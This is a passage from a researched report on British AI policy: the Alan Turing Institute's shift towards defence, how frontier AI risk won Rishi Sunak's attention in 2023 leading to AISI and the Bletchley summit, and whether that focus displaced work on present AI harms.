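The Turing had also lost some of its authority by the time AI became a concern for prime ministers. Blair and Hague, who wanted to wind it down, had complained that its recent strategy barely mentioned large language models. Adrian Smith, then its director, called their comments "ill-informed" and said they had not sought a wide range of opinions, Times Higher Education reported in June 2023. He pointed to the institute's work with industry and the public sector and its ability to convene experts from across the country. He argued that the government needed a trusted adviser on AI and should invest significantly in AI research.

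Smith had a fair case that the Turing was useful. Blaming one institute for a national weakness was also unfair, since DeepMind alone had produced the vast majority of the top AI papers by British-based researchers in 2020. But Smith did not answer the specific charge about language models, and he also asked for money from the same government that an opposition would have had to challenge.

An independent panel that reviewed the institute's first five years was less critical than Blair and Hague. It found clear value in the institute's work but thought its governance was holding it back, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). The panel also stressed the importance of sustained core funding, according to UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*.

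The institute has since done some work on language models. In spring 2025 the government commissioned a six-week project to find out how small a model could be and still reason well about a complicated task. The Turing's researchers trained one with 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to answer health questions from people's symptoms and medical history. GPT-4 has an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, about 600 times as many. The institute says its model did about as well on this task as the best large models of the time, though it could run on a laptop.

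A hospital that doesn't want to send patients' records to a company's servers could make good use of such a model, though success at one narrow task does not put an institute at the forefront of the field.

### The turn to defence

The Turing began to narrow its work before ministers demanded a focus on defence. After the five-year review, and in line with EPSRC's conditions, it examined more than 100 research projects during 2024–25 and closed, completed or spun out 78 of them. Jean Innes, who had succeeded Smith as its head, wrote that this was no reflection on the projects' quality. The institute wanted to do fewer things on a larger scale. It also spent £9.2 million more than it received that year and covered the difference from its reserves.

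Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the board in July 2025 that defence and national security projects "should form a core" of the institute's activities (quoted in UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand*, 2025). In September, Lord Vallance, a minister, told Parliament that the government wanted the institute to focus on national security, defence and sovereign capability, meaning technology that Britain can control itself.

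Staff alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding if it did not do more defence research. On 15 August the institute agreed to "step up" that work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025).

Staff also filed a formal complaint against the institute's leaders, alleging that they had misused public money, made the institute a toxic place to work and neglected the charity's mission, according to Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*. Two long-standing professors and the chief technology officer had left in the months before. Innes announced on 4 September that it was the "right time for new leadership", according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). AcademicJobs' *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review* reports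 that the Charity Commission gave the institute regulatory advice in March 2026 and closed its case, but continued to monitor how the charity was run. Doug Gurr, the chair, resigned on 1 April.

The institute had meanwhile tried to meet the government's demand without giving up its other subjects. In October 2025 it announced a programme covering defence and national security, the environment, and health (Horton, 2025, *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*). Its scientists were working on faster weather forecasts and digital copies of patients' hearts. They were also building a tool called Smoke and Mirrors, which imitates the control systems of a power grid or water station to expose what malicious software does.

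Six months later, the panel that reviewed the institute for its funder recommended the single mission of resilience, security and defence. UKRI gave the Turing until September 2026 to produce a plan for independent assessors to examine. The panel also wanted the institute to bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny, which might partly protect its researchers from the next minister's preferences.

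There is a good case for what the government did. Universities can study the ethics of AI without a national institute, but few can easily work with secret data from the intelligence agencies. Taxpayers were also entitled to ask what over 100 separate projects had achieved together. But an employee told Packer that a single focus was "too narrow", because AI matters to many national priorities and a national institute should work across them.

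Whoever is right about research, the episode weakened the institute's claim to be an impartial adviser, because it is unlikely to be fully frank with ministers about their AI policy when they have just rewritten its priorities.

### What remains of the ethics work

The ethics and policy work has survived in a smaller role. The institute describes "Digital Society and Policy" in its annual report as a developing function that will respond to demand and support its main programmes. The report also mentions an external review of the old programme. The institute still had about £600,000 set aside for safe and ethical AI in March 2025.

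Researchers who work on request can do a lot of good. For example, a department about to buy software for benefit claims might ask them whether the software treats disabled people fairly. But departments are less likely to ask the more they have to hide, and a minister would probably not commission an article like Leslie's.

George Williamson left HMGCC, the government's centre for national security engineering, to run the institute in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* that Williamson has made national resilience its main focus, from protecting critical systems to detecting disinformation backed by foreign states. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also uses the term "resilience", but Williamson does not share all of its fears. He has seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities that people in the industry give for AI wiping out humanity.

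Williamson is more worried that Britain could lose access to foreign AI. In June 2026 the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Williamson concluded that Britain needs some AI it can use without anyone's permission, and suggested that the Alan Turing Institute could build small, nationally owned models for start-ups without trying to match the budgets of the frontier companies. That October the institute advertised for a scientist to work on "sovereign language modelling", at a salary of up to £115,000 (*Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*).

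Leslie and colleagues had also asked who controls AI, but they meant the public's power over the companies and governments that decide how to use it. Williamson means Britain's power over its own supply of AI. If the imaginary hospital ran on a British model, no American official could switch the model off, but the patient at the back of the queue would have no more say than before.

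## How frontier risk won the prime minister's attention in 2023

Philosophers had been writing about AI catastrophes for about a decade, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had been warning Whitehall about them for two years, before Rishi Sunak took up the subject in 2023. On 24 April his government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce that was supposed to help Britain build AI and use it in public services. About eight weeks later, on 18 June, it named as chair Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently argued for slowing the race to build godlike AI, and safety research became a key part of the job. A good explanation of why frontier risk won has to cover what happened between those dates.

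### From sovereign capability to safety

Ministers first mentioned the Taskforce in March 2023, in an update to their review of security and foreign policy. They set out its purpose a month later, in the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The £100 million would pay for infrastructure and for AI systems in public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capabilities and hoped for faster diagnoses, better drugs and less paperwork for teachers.

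Safety was already part of the plan. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called the safety and reliability of AI systems the greatest capability Britain could develop, because people and businesses would then trust them enough to adopt them. But she meant dependable products, and the announcement did not mention extinction or engineered viruses.

Government announcements and the history by Ritchie and colleagues supply most of the dates that follow:

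| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calls for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
| April | Hogarth's essay appears in the Financial Times |
| 24 April | The government announces £100 million for the Taskforce |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street |
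| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction |
| Early June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 12 June | Sunak says the three companies will give Britain "early or priority access" to their models |
| 18 June | Hogarth becomes chair of the Taskforce |
| September | The government renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce |
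| 1–2 November | Britain hosts the Bletchley summit and turns the Taskforce into AISI |

By June the emphasis had moved towards safety. In the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers still promised growth and better services, but they wanted the Taskforce to concentrate on "cutting-edge safety research" before the summit. Hogarth put it more bluntly on Twitter: "We have £100m to spend on AI safety." *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, a post on the effective altruist EA Forum, passed his thread on to potential recruits. This was the same £100 million that had been set aside in April for a different purpose.

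Sunak himself then warned, in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given on 26 October, that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that in the most extreme and unlikely cases people might lose control of it. A week later 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute as the Taskforce made permanent. In the institute's founding paper, the government gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI.

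Ritchie and colleagues point out that in 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit on the ethics of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019. Sunak's government revived the format with a different subject.

### What happened on 24 May

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of the Downing Street meeting. Sunak and his officials met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. After discussing the economy, Sunak surprised them by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to the summit and got each of them to agree to let Britain test their models before release.

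But the declaration came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists all three men as signatories and explains that the organisation confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so it must have collected many of them before that date. The three could have signed by 24 May, and Sunak could have heard about it privately. The two unnamed people who described the meeting to TIME more than a year later may also have conflated a conversation in May with the following week's news.

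Documents from the time don't settle how frontier risk won Sunak's attention. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement issued on the day of the meeting, Sunak and his guests discussed risks from disinformation to "existential threats". It doesn't mention the declaration on extinction risk, which appeared the following Tuesday. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* quotes him telling broadcasters that Tuesday that he had met the company heads "last week" to discuss guardrails. Sunak had therefore discussed existential risk with the companies before the declaration was public, so its publication cannot have prompted the meeting.

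Accounts also differ on who wanted a summit. TIME reports that Sunak invited the company heads to one Britain was already planning, while Ritchie and colleagues report that the three argued Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. Both could be true, since the three could have recommended a summit and then been invited to it. Either way, the companies were in favour.

### The policy entrepreneurs

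In a 1984 book, the American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why some issues reach the top of a government's agenda while others, just as serious, never do. He had studied health and transport policy in Washington, and he concluded that problems, solutions and politics develop largely independently of one another. Events turn conditions that people had tolerated into problems. Specialists work on solutions, often for years and often before anyone has a problem to apply them to. Politics changes with elections, public moods and the ambitions of whoever is in office. When the three come together, a policy window opens, and someone has to connect them before it closes. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs.

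Britain in 2023 fits this model closely. ChatGPT provided the problem, a small team of experts inside the state provided a solution, and a new prime minister who liked technology and needed an international role provided the politics. But nearly every policy that succeeds fits the model in hindsight, because there is always some problem, some proposal and some willing minister to point to. We can use the model to decide where to look, but not to determine which of the three mattered most.

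Matt Clifford made the connection. He ran Entrepreneur First, which backs people who want to found technology companies, and chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to *Matt Clifford* (Clarke, 2025), the investor Reid Hoffman, who was then on OpenAI's board, showed Clifford ChatGPT on a laptop after a board meeting in the summer of 2022, months before its release. Clifford was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, according to TIME, and helped to design the Taskforce in spring 2023. He advised ministers on it while they looked for a chair, and later became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit.

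Henry de Zoete had worked for Michael Gove's education department and the Vote Leave campaign, and then with Altman in Silicon Valley. He sat on the Cabinet Office's board from 2020, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. As Sunak's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, he led the work on both AISI and the summit, according to the UK Government's *Henry De Zoete*, and he now runs AISI.

Of the three, Hogarth comes closest to Kingdon's idea of someone who stakes a reputation on a cause. He had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and a venture capital fund, and since 2018 had co-written an annual report on the state of AI. He signed the March letter calling for a pause. When he became chair, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe.

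Officials did much of the work, though they appear less often in such stories. Entrepreneurs are easy to overrate because they give interviews and civil servants mostly don't. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) refers to Nitarshan Rajkumar, a leading figure behind the summit who had spent two years as a policy adviser in the technology department and its predecessor.

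### ChatGPT and the scientists' warnings

The simplest explanation is that the technology frightened people. If so, official interest should have risen after ChatGPT appeared and again as eminent scientists spoke out, both in Britain and in other countries.

ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's systems, left Google to speak freely about the danger of AI. In June the European Parliament added general-purpose AI to its draft law, and in October President Biden ordered American developers to report on their most advanced models. Donelan later called ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment for humanity".

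Clifford gave MPs a more specific reason for acting quickly, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI was rumoured to have spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and he expected companies to spend ten to a hundred times as much on the models they would release in 2024. Models had so far become more capable as spending rose, but nobody could predict what the new ones would be able to do. OpenAI had taken six months to test GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, and Clifford doubted that any company would wait so long again. He was defending a summit he had helped to organise, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives, and it explains why ministers might have wanted their own testers within months.

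The March white paper, published four months after ChatGPT and around the same time as the pause letter, still called rules for foundation models premature. The April announcement was mostly about adoption. On 13 May the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that ministers preferred a light touch even though civil servants had warned them of an existential threat, as reported in LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023). If Russell was right, the warning had reached the government before the policy changed, so it can't by itself explain why Sunak acted on it in June.

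ChatGPT made up legal cases and wrote students' essays, so it could just as easily have started a national argument about jobs, cheating or disinformation as about extinction, and in many places it did. The shock of ChatGPT explains why Sunak needed a policy on AI, but understanding why he chose the one he did requires looking at who was talking to him.

### Access to Downing Street

In *The silent coup*, a long report for the New Statesman, Dunn (2026) traces the private warnings to before the meeting of 24 May. De Zoete told Simon Case, then head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had visited the White House and admitted that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. He arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. Early in 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing deepfake of his own voice. Hinton went to see Alex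 Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, and reportedly asked what a superintelligence might get people to do, given that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting".

The policy resembles what the visitors said, as we would expect if access decided the matter. Before the summit Sunak complained that only the companies that built frontier models were testing them, and that even those companies did not fully understand the technology. This is very close to the admission that de Zoete had arranged for officials to hear. The timing also fits this explanation better than it fits ChatGPT as the cause. Within four weeks of 24 May Sunak had announced a summit, an agreement on access to models and a new chair for the Taskforce.

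But plenty of people with other messages could also get appointments. Two days after the Downing Street meeting, Sunak discussed opportunities for growth with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). One former official remembers Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's chief lobbyist, protesting that the government was putting people off AI. If Dunn has the date right, April's plans did not visibly change after Altman's demonstration.

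Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. When he addressed Keir Starmer's cabinet in November 2024, Dunn writes, he presented AI as a solution to the government's problems, which delighted ministers who had just discovered how little money they had. Hassabis had much the same access to both governments but left them with very different impressions. This suggests that access has limited influence, and that prime ministers take from such meetings what they already need.

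This explanation also has the weakest witnesses. Most of Dunn's interviewees are anonymous, and people who worked in Downing Street have reason to remember themselves as prescient. Dunn says de Zoete arrived in 2022, but de Zoete's official biography dates his post as Sunak's AI adviser from 2023, so it is unclear what role he held when he arranged the briefing. Sunak is not a disinterested witness either. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business appointment application* (2025) records that he sought clearance in 2025 for a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. That is a reason to check his account of events in 2023 against documents written at the time, though it is not evidence about his motives then.

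### A solution that needed no law

One explanation is that ministers prefer problems they can act on within months, and frontier risk won the prime minister's attention because it came with a cheap, quick remedy. If so, we would expect the government to have taken up the parts of the frontier agenda that needed only money and phone calls, and to have left those that needed Parliament to act.

The public record supports this explanation better than any other. The £100 million was already available, and it was much less than the roughly £900 million that ministers had promised for computing power. The Taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, so its chair reported directly to the prime minister and could make decisions without the usual delays. The companies gave access voluntarily, and Clifford told MPs that they could, in theory, "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". AISI was not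 a regulator, and just before the summit Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 18 recommendations would have required legislation and larger budgets for regulators. A new law would have contradicted a white paper that ministers had published only in March, and the recommendations came out in July, after the main decisions had been made. Framing AI as a frontier risk also gave Sunak fewer people to persuade. Three men who could speak for much of the frontier industry were able to attend a single meeting, while the employers, councils and hospitals that might be using biased systems were too numerous to bring together.

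TIME reports that when Sunak announced the agreement on access, a small team in Downing Street was still working out what it meant. The British side asked for the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they had in mind through an ordinary chat window, so they dropped the request and admitted privately that they should never have made it.

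The government's testers still worried that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the government's questions, and the testers agreed to keep classified information out of the models. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, a tester would ask about a harmless one and judge whether the advice would also apply to the dangerous one.

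Clifford's testimony is hard to reconcile with part of TIME's account. On 8 November he told MPs that the government had "not asked at this stage" for full model weights, because it did not need them. He may have been referring only to the agreements then under negotiation. If he meant the whole summer, either he or TIME's sources are wrong.

Low cost and an easy start explain why Britain got a testing body and a summit instead of a statute, but not why its testers began with pathogens and cyberattacks. With £100 million and no new law, the Taskforce could have spent its first year checking whether AI tools that read medical scans miss disease in some groups of patients. AISI's founding paper lists biased outputs and discrimination among the things the institute might test for. The testers began with pathogens and cyberattacks partly because only governments have the secret knowledge needed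 to test for them, as both Clifford and AISI's founders argued.

### Philanthropic money

Some critics have looked for an explanation in the money behind the AI safety movement. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) focuses on Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who became an adviser to the Taskforce. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American funder close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million while Christiano was working for OpenAI and advising the funder. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, later became an adviser to Christiano's research centre, which was working with the government on the summit. Byline Times asked the technology department whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI and got no answer.

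The department should have answered. But Christiano joined too late to explain how Sunak's mind changed. By then, Hogarth had taken over, and the government had already announced the summit and turned the Taskforce towards safety. If donors had steered the decision, one would expect people they funded to have been involved in April and May. The people known to have been involved then made their careers in technology companies, venture capital and Conservative politics. Byline Times, which is a campaigning outlet, documents connections but doesn't show that any of them altered a decision.

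Money of this kind probably had its influence earlier and more gradually. Donors sympathetic to effective altruism had spent years paying for research on catastrophic risk, including at small organisations that tested models for dangerous abilities. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for AI, told the same committee of MPs that before the summit the government had relied for technical expertise on a small set of outside groups, some of them tiny. Without those donors, Hogarth would have had fewer experts to call on, and Sunak might still have held a summit but with less to present.

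Like the donors, DeepMind's founders had connections. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, reports that Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. This commercial tie was closer to the decision than any grant, because Clifford was helping to design the body that would test DeepMind's models. It doesn't show that he did DeepMind any favours, and the body asked the companies for more than they wanted to give.

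### What Sunak and the companies stood to gain

Sunak never sounded convinced that AI would soon end humanity. Asked at London Tech Week in June whether it posed an existential risk, he talked about jobs and misuse, and then about risks that "some would call existential", according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement, sat beside him. The Independent also describes Hassabis as a government adviser on AI.

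Sunak was much less hesitant about Britain's place in the world, and wanted the country to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Britain had left the European Union and could no longer shape its AI law. It could not outspend America, and Google had owned DeepMind since 2014. Dunn concludes that Sunak had little choice but to seek a role as a convener. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government the week before the Bletchley summit, Gill wrote that Sunak deserved credit for trying. Afterwards, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill counted the attendance of the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, among the summit's successes.

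The government judged the summit by who came and what they signed, as we would expect if this was what Sunak wanted. Clifford told MPs that the summit's most significant result was to put AI safety on the international agenda, and that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy with that alone. But the Americans announced their own safety institute during the summit, and Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that they did not want to cede much of the leadership to Britain.

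Diplomacy explains the turn towards safety better than growth does. Sunak wanted growth, since productivity was poor and business investment stagnant, but the April plan already promised it, so the wish for growth alone doesn't explain why he changed the plan in June. A summit on safety brought China and the United States together, which a summit on productivity would probably not have done. Britain also had something to offer on safety, including DeepMind's London headquarters and the intelligence agency GCHQ, whose head joined the Taskforce's advisory board.

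The companies kept their model weights, faced no new law, and gained a respectable partner in testing for dangers they said worried them. A government determined to please the industry might have reached much the same result. But the industry didn't agree on what it wanted. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, and Clegg thought the whole emphasis on such risks was harmful. The companies that did cooperate gave Britain something no other government had obtained, according to TIME. British officials don't look captured by the industry, since they opened negotiations by demanding its most valuable property, the weights, although their retreat showed that the companies had more power.

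Self-interest alone also doesn't easily explain why Sunak took the political risk of inviting China, to which some Conservatives objected strongly. His team went ahead because it thought an agreement without China would mean much less.

### Rival advisers in a new department

People with other views of AI might have stopped or redirected all this from a stronger position. Dunn describes a government in some disorder. The technology department was a few months old, and one person told Dunn that many of its officials spent months without an office, email addresses or equipment. Several bodies competed for control of AI policy, and none could give orders to another department. Senior officials relied on universities for technical understanding. Dunn's interviewees thought this was a mistake and wanted advice from people who had worked in technology companies.

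Dunn's general account is plausible, but some of the details are wrong. One source said scornfully that the Office for AI had published nothing in 2023, but Ritchie and colleagues credit it as joint publisher of the March white paper, the most important British document on AI regulation that year. Dunn's list of rivals in the months after ChatGPT also includes AISI, which did not exist until November. Dunn's sources took part in these fights, and some of them were on the winning side.

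Outside government, the Alan Turing Institute was the obvious candidate to offer Sunak a different account, but its authority was already low. Its chair, Doug Gurr, congratulates ministers on their investment in the April announcement, while the June announcement quotes only Hogarth and two members of the government. Mian told MPs that the department had held events and discussions with the Turing, the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade body techUK before the summit. Sunak had already chosen the subject by then.

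People concerned with fairness and accountability did have some influence on the government, and ministers had borrowed ideas from the Ada Lovelace Institute for the white paper. But that influence was in the department, where officials write white papers and run consultations, while the decisions of May and June came from Downing Street. A stronger Turing Institute might have taken part in those decisions, and might also have used the opportunity to ask for research money, as its director did in June.

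### How much the think tanks mattered

None of the four institutes published anything between 24 April and early June that could have caused the change. Blair and Hague's report on AI appeared on 13 June, after Sunak had announced the summit, and the guide by CETaS and CLTR came out in August. Think tanks may have influenced Sunak in private conversations, but nobody has produced evidence that one swayed him in those weeks, whereas his meeting with the company heads is officially recorded.

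The closest match between a think tank's proposal and the government's plans came earlier, in the policy that Sunak partly set aside. Two months after Blair and Hague asked for British-built AI in public services, ministers promised sovereign capabilities and money for public service procurement. Marc Warner of Faculty, which later partnered with the Blair Institute, welcomed the announcement in the same press release as Gurr. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, and Clifford may have reached the same view independently. But if the Blair Institute shaped the Taskforce at all, it more likely shaped the early plan to build and buy AI than the later work of testing it.

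Sunak, by contrast, took up the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's subject, though no one can show that the Centre persuaded him to. In Kingdon's terms, the Centre belongs with the specialists who prepare ideas in advance. The civil servants whom Russell mentioned in May 2023 could have learned to worry about existential risk from the Centre, from Oxford and Cambridge researchers, or from the newspapers. The Centre's circle also supplied staff, including Jade Leung.

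Without the Centre, Sunak would probably still have met the company heads, held a summit and created something like AISI, though perhaps with fewer people who knew the subject. The same outcome seems less likely without Clifford and de Zoete, who knew both the companies and the government, or without company heads willing to tell a prime minister that their own products might be dangerous. Sunak would also have been hard to replace, because a prime minister with no interest in technology might have left the matter to the department, whose plan in spring 2023 was the white paper.

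## Whether attention to frontier risk came at the expense of present harms

Many people who had spent years working on biased software, surveillance and automated decisions thought that Sunak's interest in frontier risk had set back their work. Their charge, the displacement claim, is that attention to frontier risk caused the public and ministers to do less about present harms than they otherwise would have.

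Neglect of present harms doesn't by itself show that attention to frontier risk displaced them, because the equalities regulator was already neglecting AI when hardly anyone in Whitehall talked about catastrophes. To show displacement, a critic has to identify something that work on present harms lost, or would otherwise have gained, such as public concern, ministers' time and money, or a place in the meetings where policy takes shape. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because a voter may still worry about unfair loan decisions while the official who could do something about them is busy organising a summit.

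### Public concern

The psychological version of the claim is that stories about extinction use up people's capacity for worry. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

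Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

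The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm than the control group did. In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

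One result does suggest a distraction effect. In the May experiment, the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in June. But May was the only experiment with British participants, and the main results pool the two countries, so a small distraction effect among British readers remains possible.

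The design also has limits that apply in both countries. Participants read a handful of headlines once, which is unlike months of news coverage, and by 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of that coverage. The central questions used a separate scale for each kind of risk, so people could worry about everything without having to set priorities, as a minister dividing up a budget must.

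Attention to frontier risk probably did not displace public concern about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write as campaigners who want the public more engaged with AI policy. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for this view. In Britain, the share of people who said laws would make them more comfortable with AI rose between late 2022 and late 2024, the period when any displacement should have appeared.

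The experiments don't settle what happened inside government. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, counts them as evidence against the idea that frontier risk distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open what they mean for institutions, funding and expertise.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Most people who make the displacement claim have institutions in mind, and they usually make it in newspapers and interviews without spelling out the steps of the argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to spell them out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that, if it has those effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes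 it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They are sceptical throughout, but much of their evidence is American, and Britain in 2023 fits parts of the argument better:

| Alleged effect | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT explains the investment more simply | Ministers promised £900 million for computing power before they took up frontier risk |
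| Technology executives dominate policy and argue for self-regulation | Executives also dominated policy on tobacco and energy, where they played risks down | Three company heads met Sunak in May 2023 and made voluntary promises |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of this, and Google withdrew an image generator over biased results | Some companies warned of extinction, but Meta's chief lobbyist objected |
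| Politicians concentrate on laws for future AI | California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In February 2024 ministers made the case for binding rules on the most advanced models |

Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention and money are not always zero-sum. A government alarmed about pandemics might hire engineers who also notice discrimination. They accept that some trade-offs could exist, since removing prejudice from a model's training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, but they find the argument largely unsupported. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, though this doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound.

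They are only half right about the executives. The companies' power did come from owning the models rather than from anyone's theory of extinction. But the people who build frontier models are the obvious guests for a meeting about what those models might do, whereas a meeting about benefits decisions would have had a different guest list. The choice of subject therefore gave the companies a further advantage.

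They also defend the Bletchley summit's focus by comparing it with climate summits, which give priority to global warming over habitat loss. The comparison is only partly fair, because governments hold separate summits on biodiversity, while Britain held no second summit on discrimination.

A different reply is that frontier risk deserved the attention whatever it displaced. In 2023 an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's response, applies the ordinary risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good answer to someone who thinks a catastrophe is merely unlikely, but a minister can't use it to work out how much of the budget to spend on the risk.

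### Money and officials' time

The sums that ministers promised in 2023 and early 2024 look lopsided:

| Purpose | Amount promised |
|---|---|
| Advanced computing facilities | £900 million in March 2023 and £500 million more that November |
| AISI | About £400 million to the end of the decade |
| AI skills for existing regulators | £10 million over two financial years |
| Fairness Innovation Challenge, run by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | £400,000 |

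Viscount Camrose, then minister for AI, put AISI's budget at about £65 million a year, according to the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Regulators were to share £10 million, or £5 million a year, so AISI's annual budget was about thirteen times as large. The gap partly reflects what each body does. About 87% of AISI's budget for its first financial year was capital spending, because testing advanced models takes equipment. The regulators' money supplemented their existing budgets.

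Some of them badly needed it. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) lists the relevant staff at ten regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority had more than 75 data scientists, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts. The medicines regulator, which would oversee the imaginary hospital's scan reader, had one and a half specialists in AI governance. The equalities regulator had no AI governance specialists or data scientists. It wanted to hire some but had little money, and a small fraction of AISI's budget would have made a large difference to it.

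No public document shows that ministers had planned a larger sum for regulators and cut it to pay for AISI's safety testing. The regulators' £10 million came in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, as part of a package of more than £100 million described in the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. The summit may even have helped regulators get the money, by making it embarrassing to leave them with nothing.

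The frontier agenda demonstrably displaced the April 2023 plan to build AI and use it in public services. When the Taskforce became AISI, those aims stayed behind in the technology department as "policy functions". If any think tank had reason to complain about funding in 2023, it was the Tony Blair Institute, whose agenda resembled the original plan.

Officials' time is a separate question. The white paper relied on central teams to support the regulators. In November, regulators told the Lords committee that they didn't know what was happening with these teams. When Baroness Harding, a committee member, then asked for the central risk function's budget, the official in charge of AI regulation could not give it. The department later counted 23 people in the central functions, ten of them working on risk.

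Camrose acknowledged to the Lords committee that a great deal of effort had gone into the Taskforce and the summit. Ministers had held 100 meetings with outsiders before Bletchley. The same new department was responsible for both the summit and the support for regulators, and work on the summit very likely delayed that support. The committee concluded that the slowness "reflects prioritisation choices".

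But the summit cannot explain all of the delay. Months after it ended, ministers had announced the £10 million for regulators but were still working out how to distribute it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. They expected to open the fund that summer.

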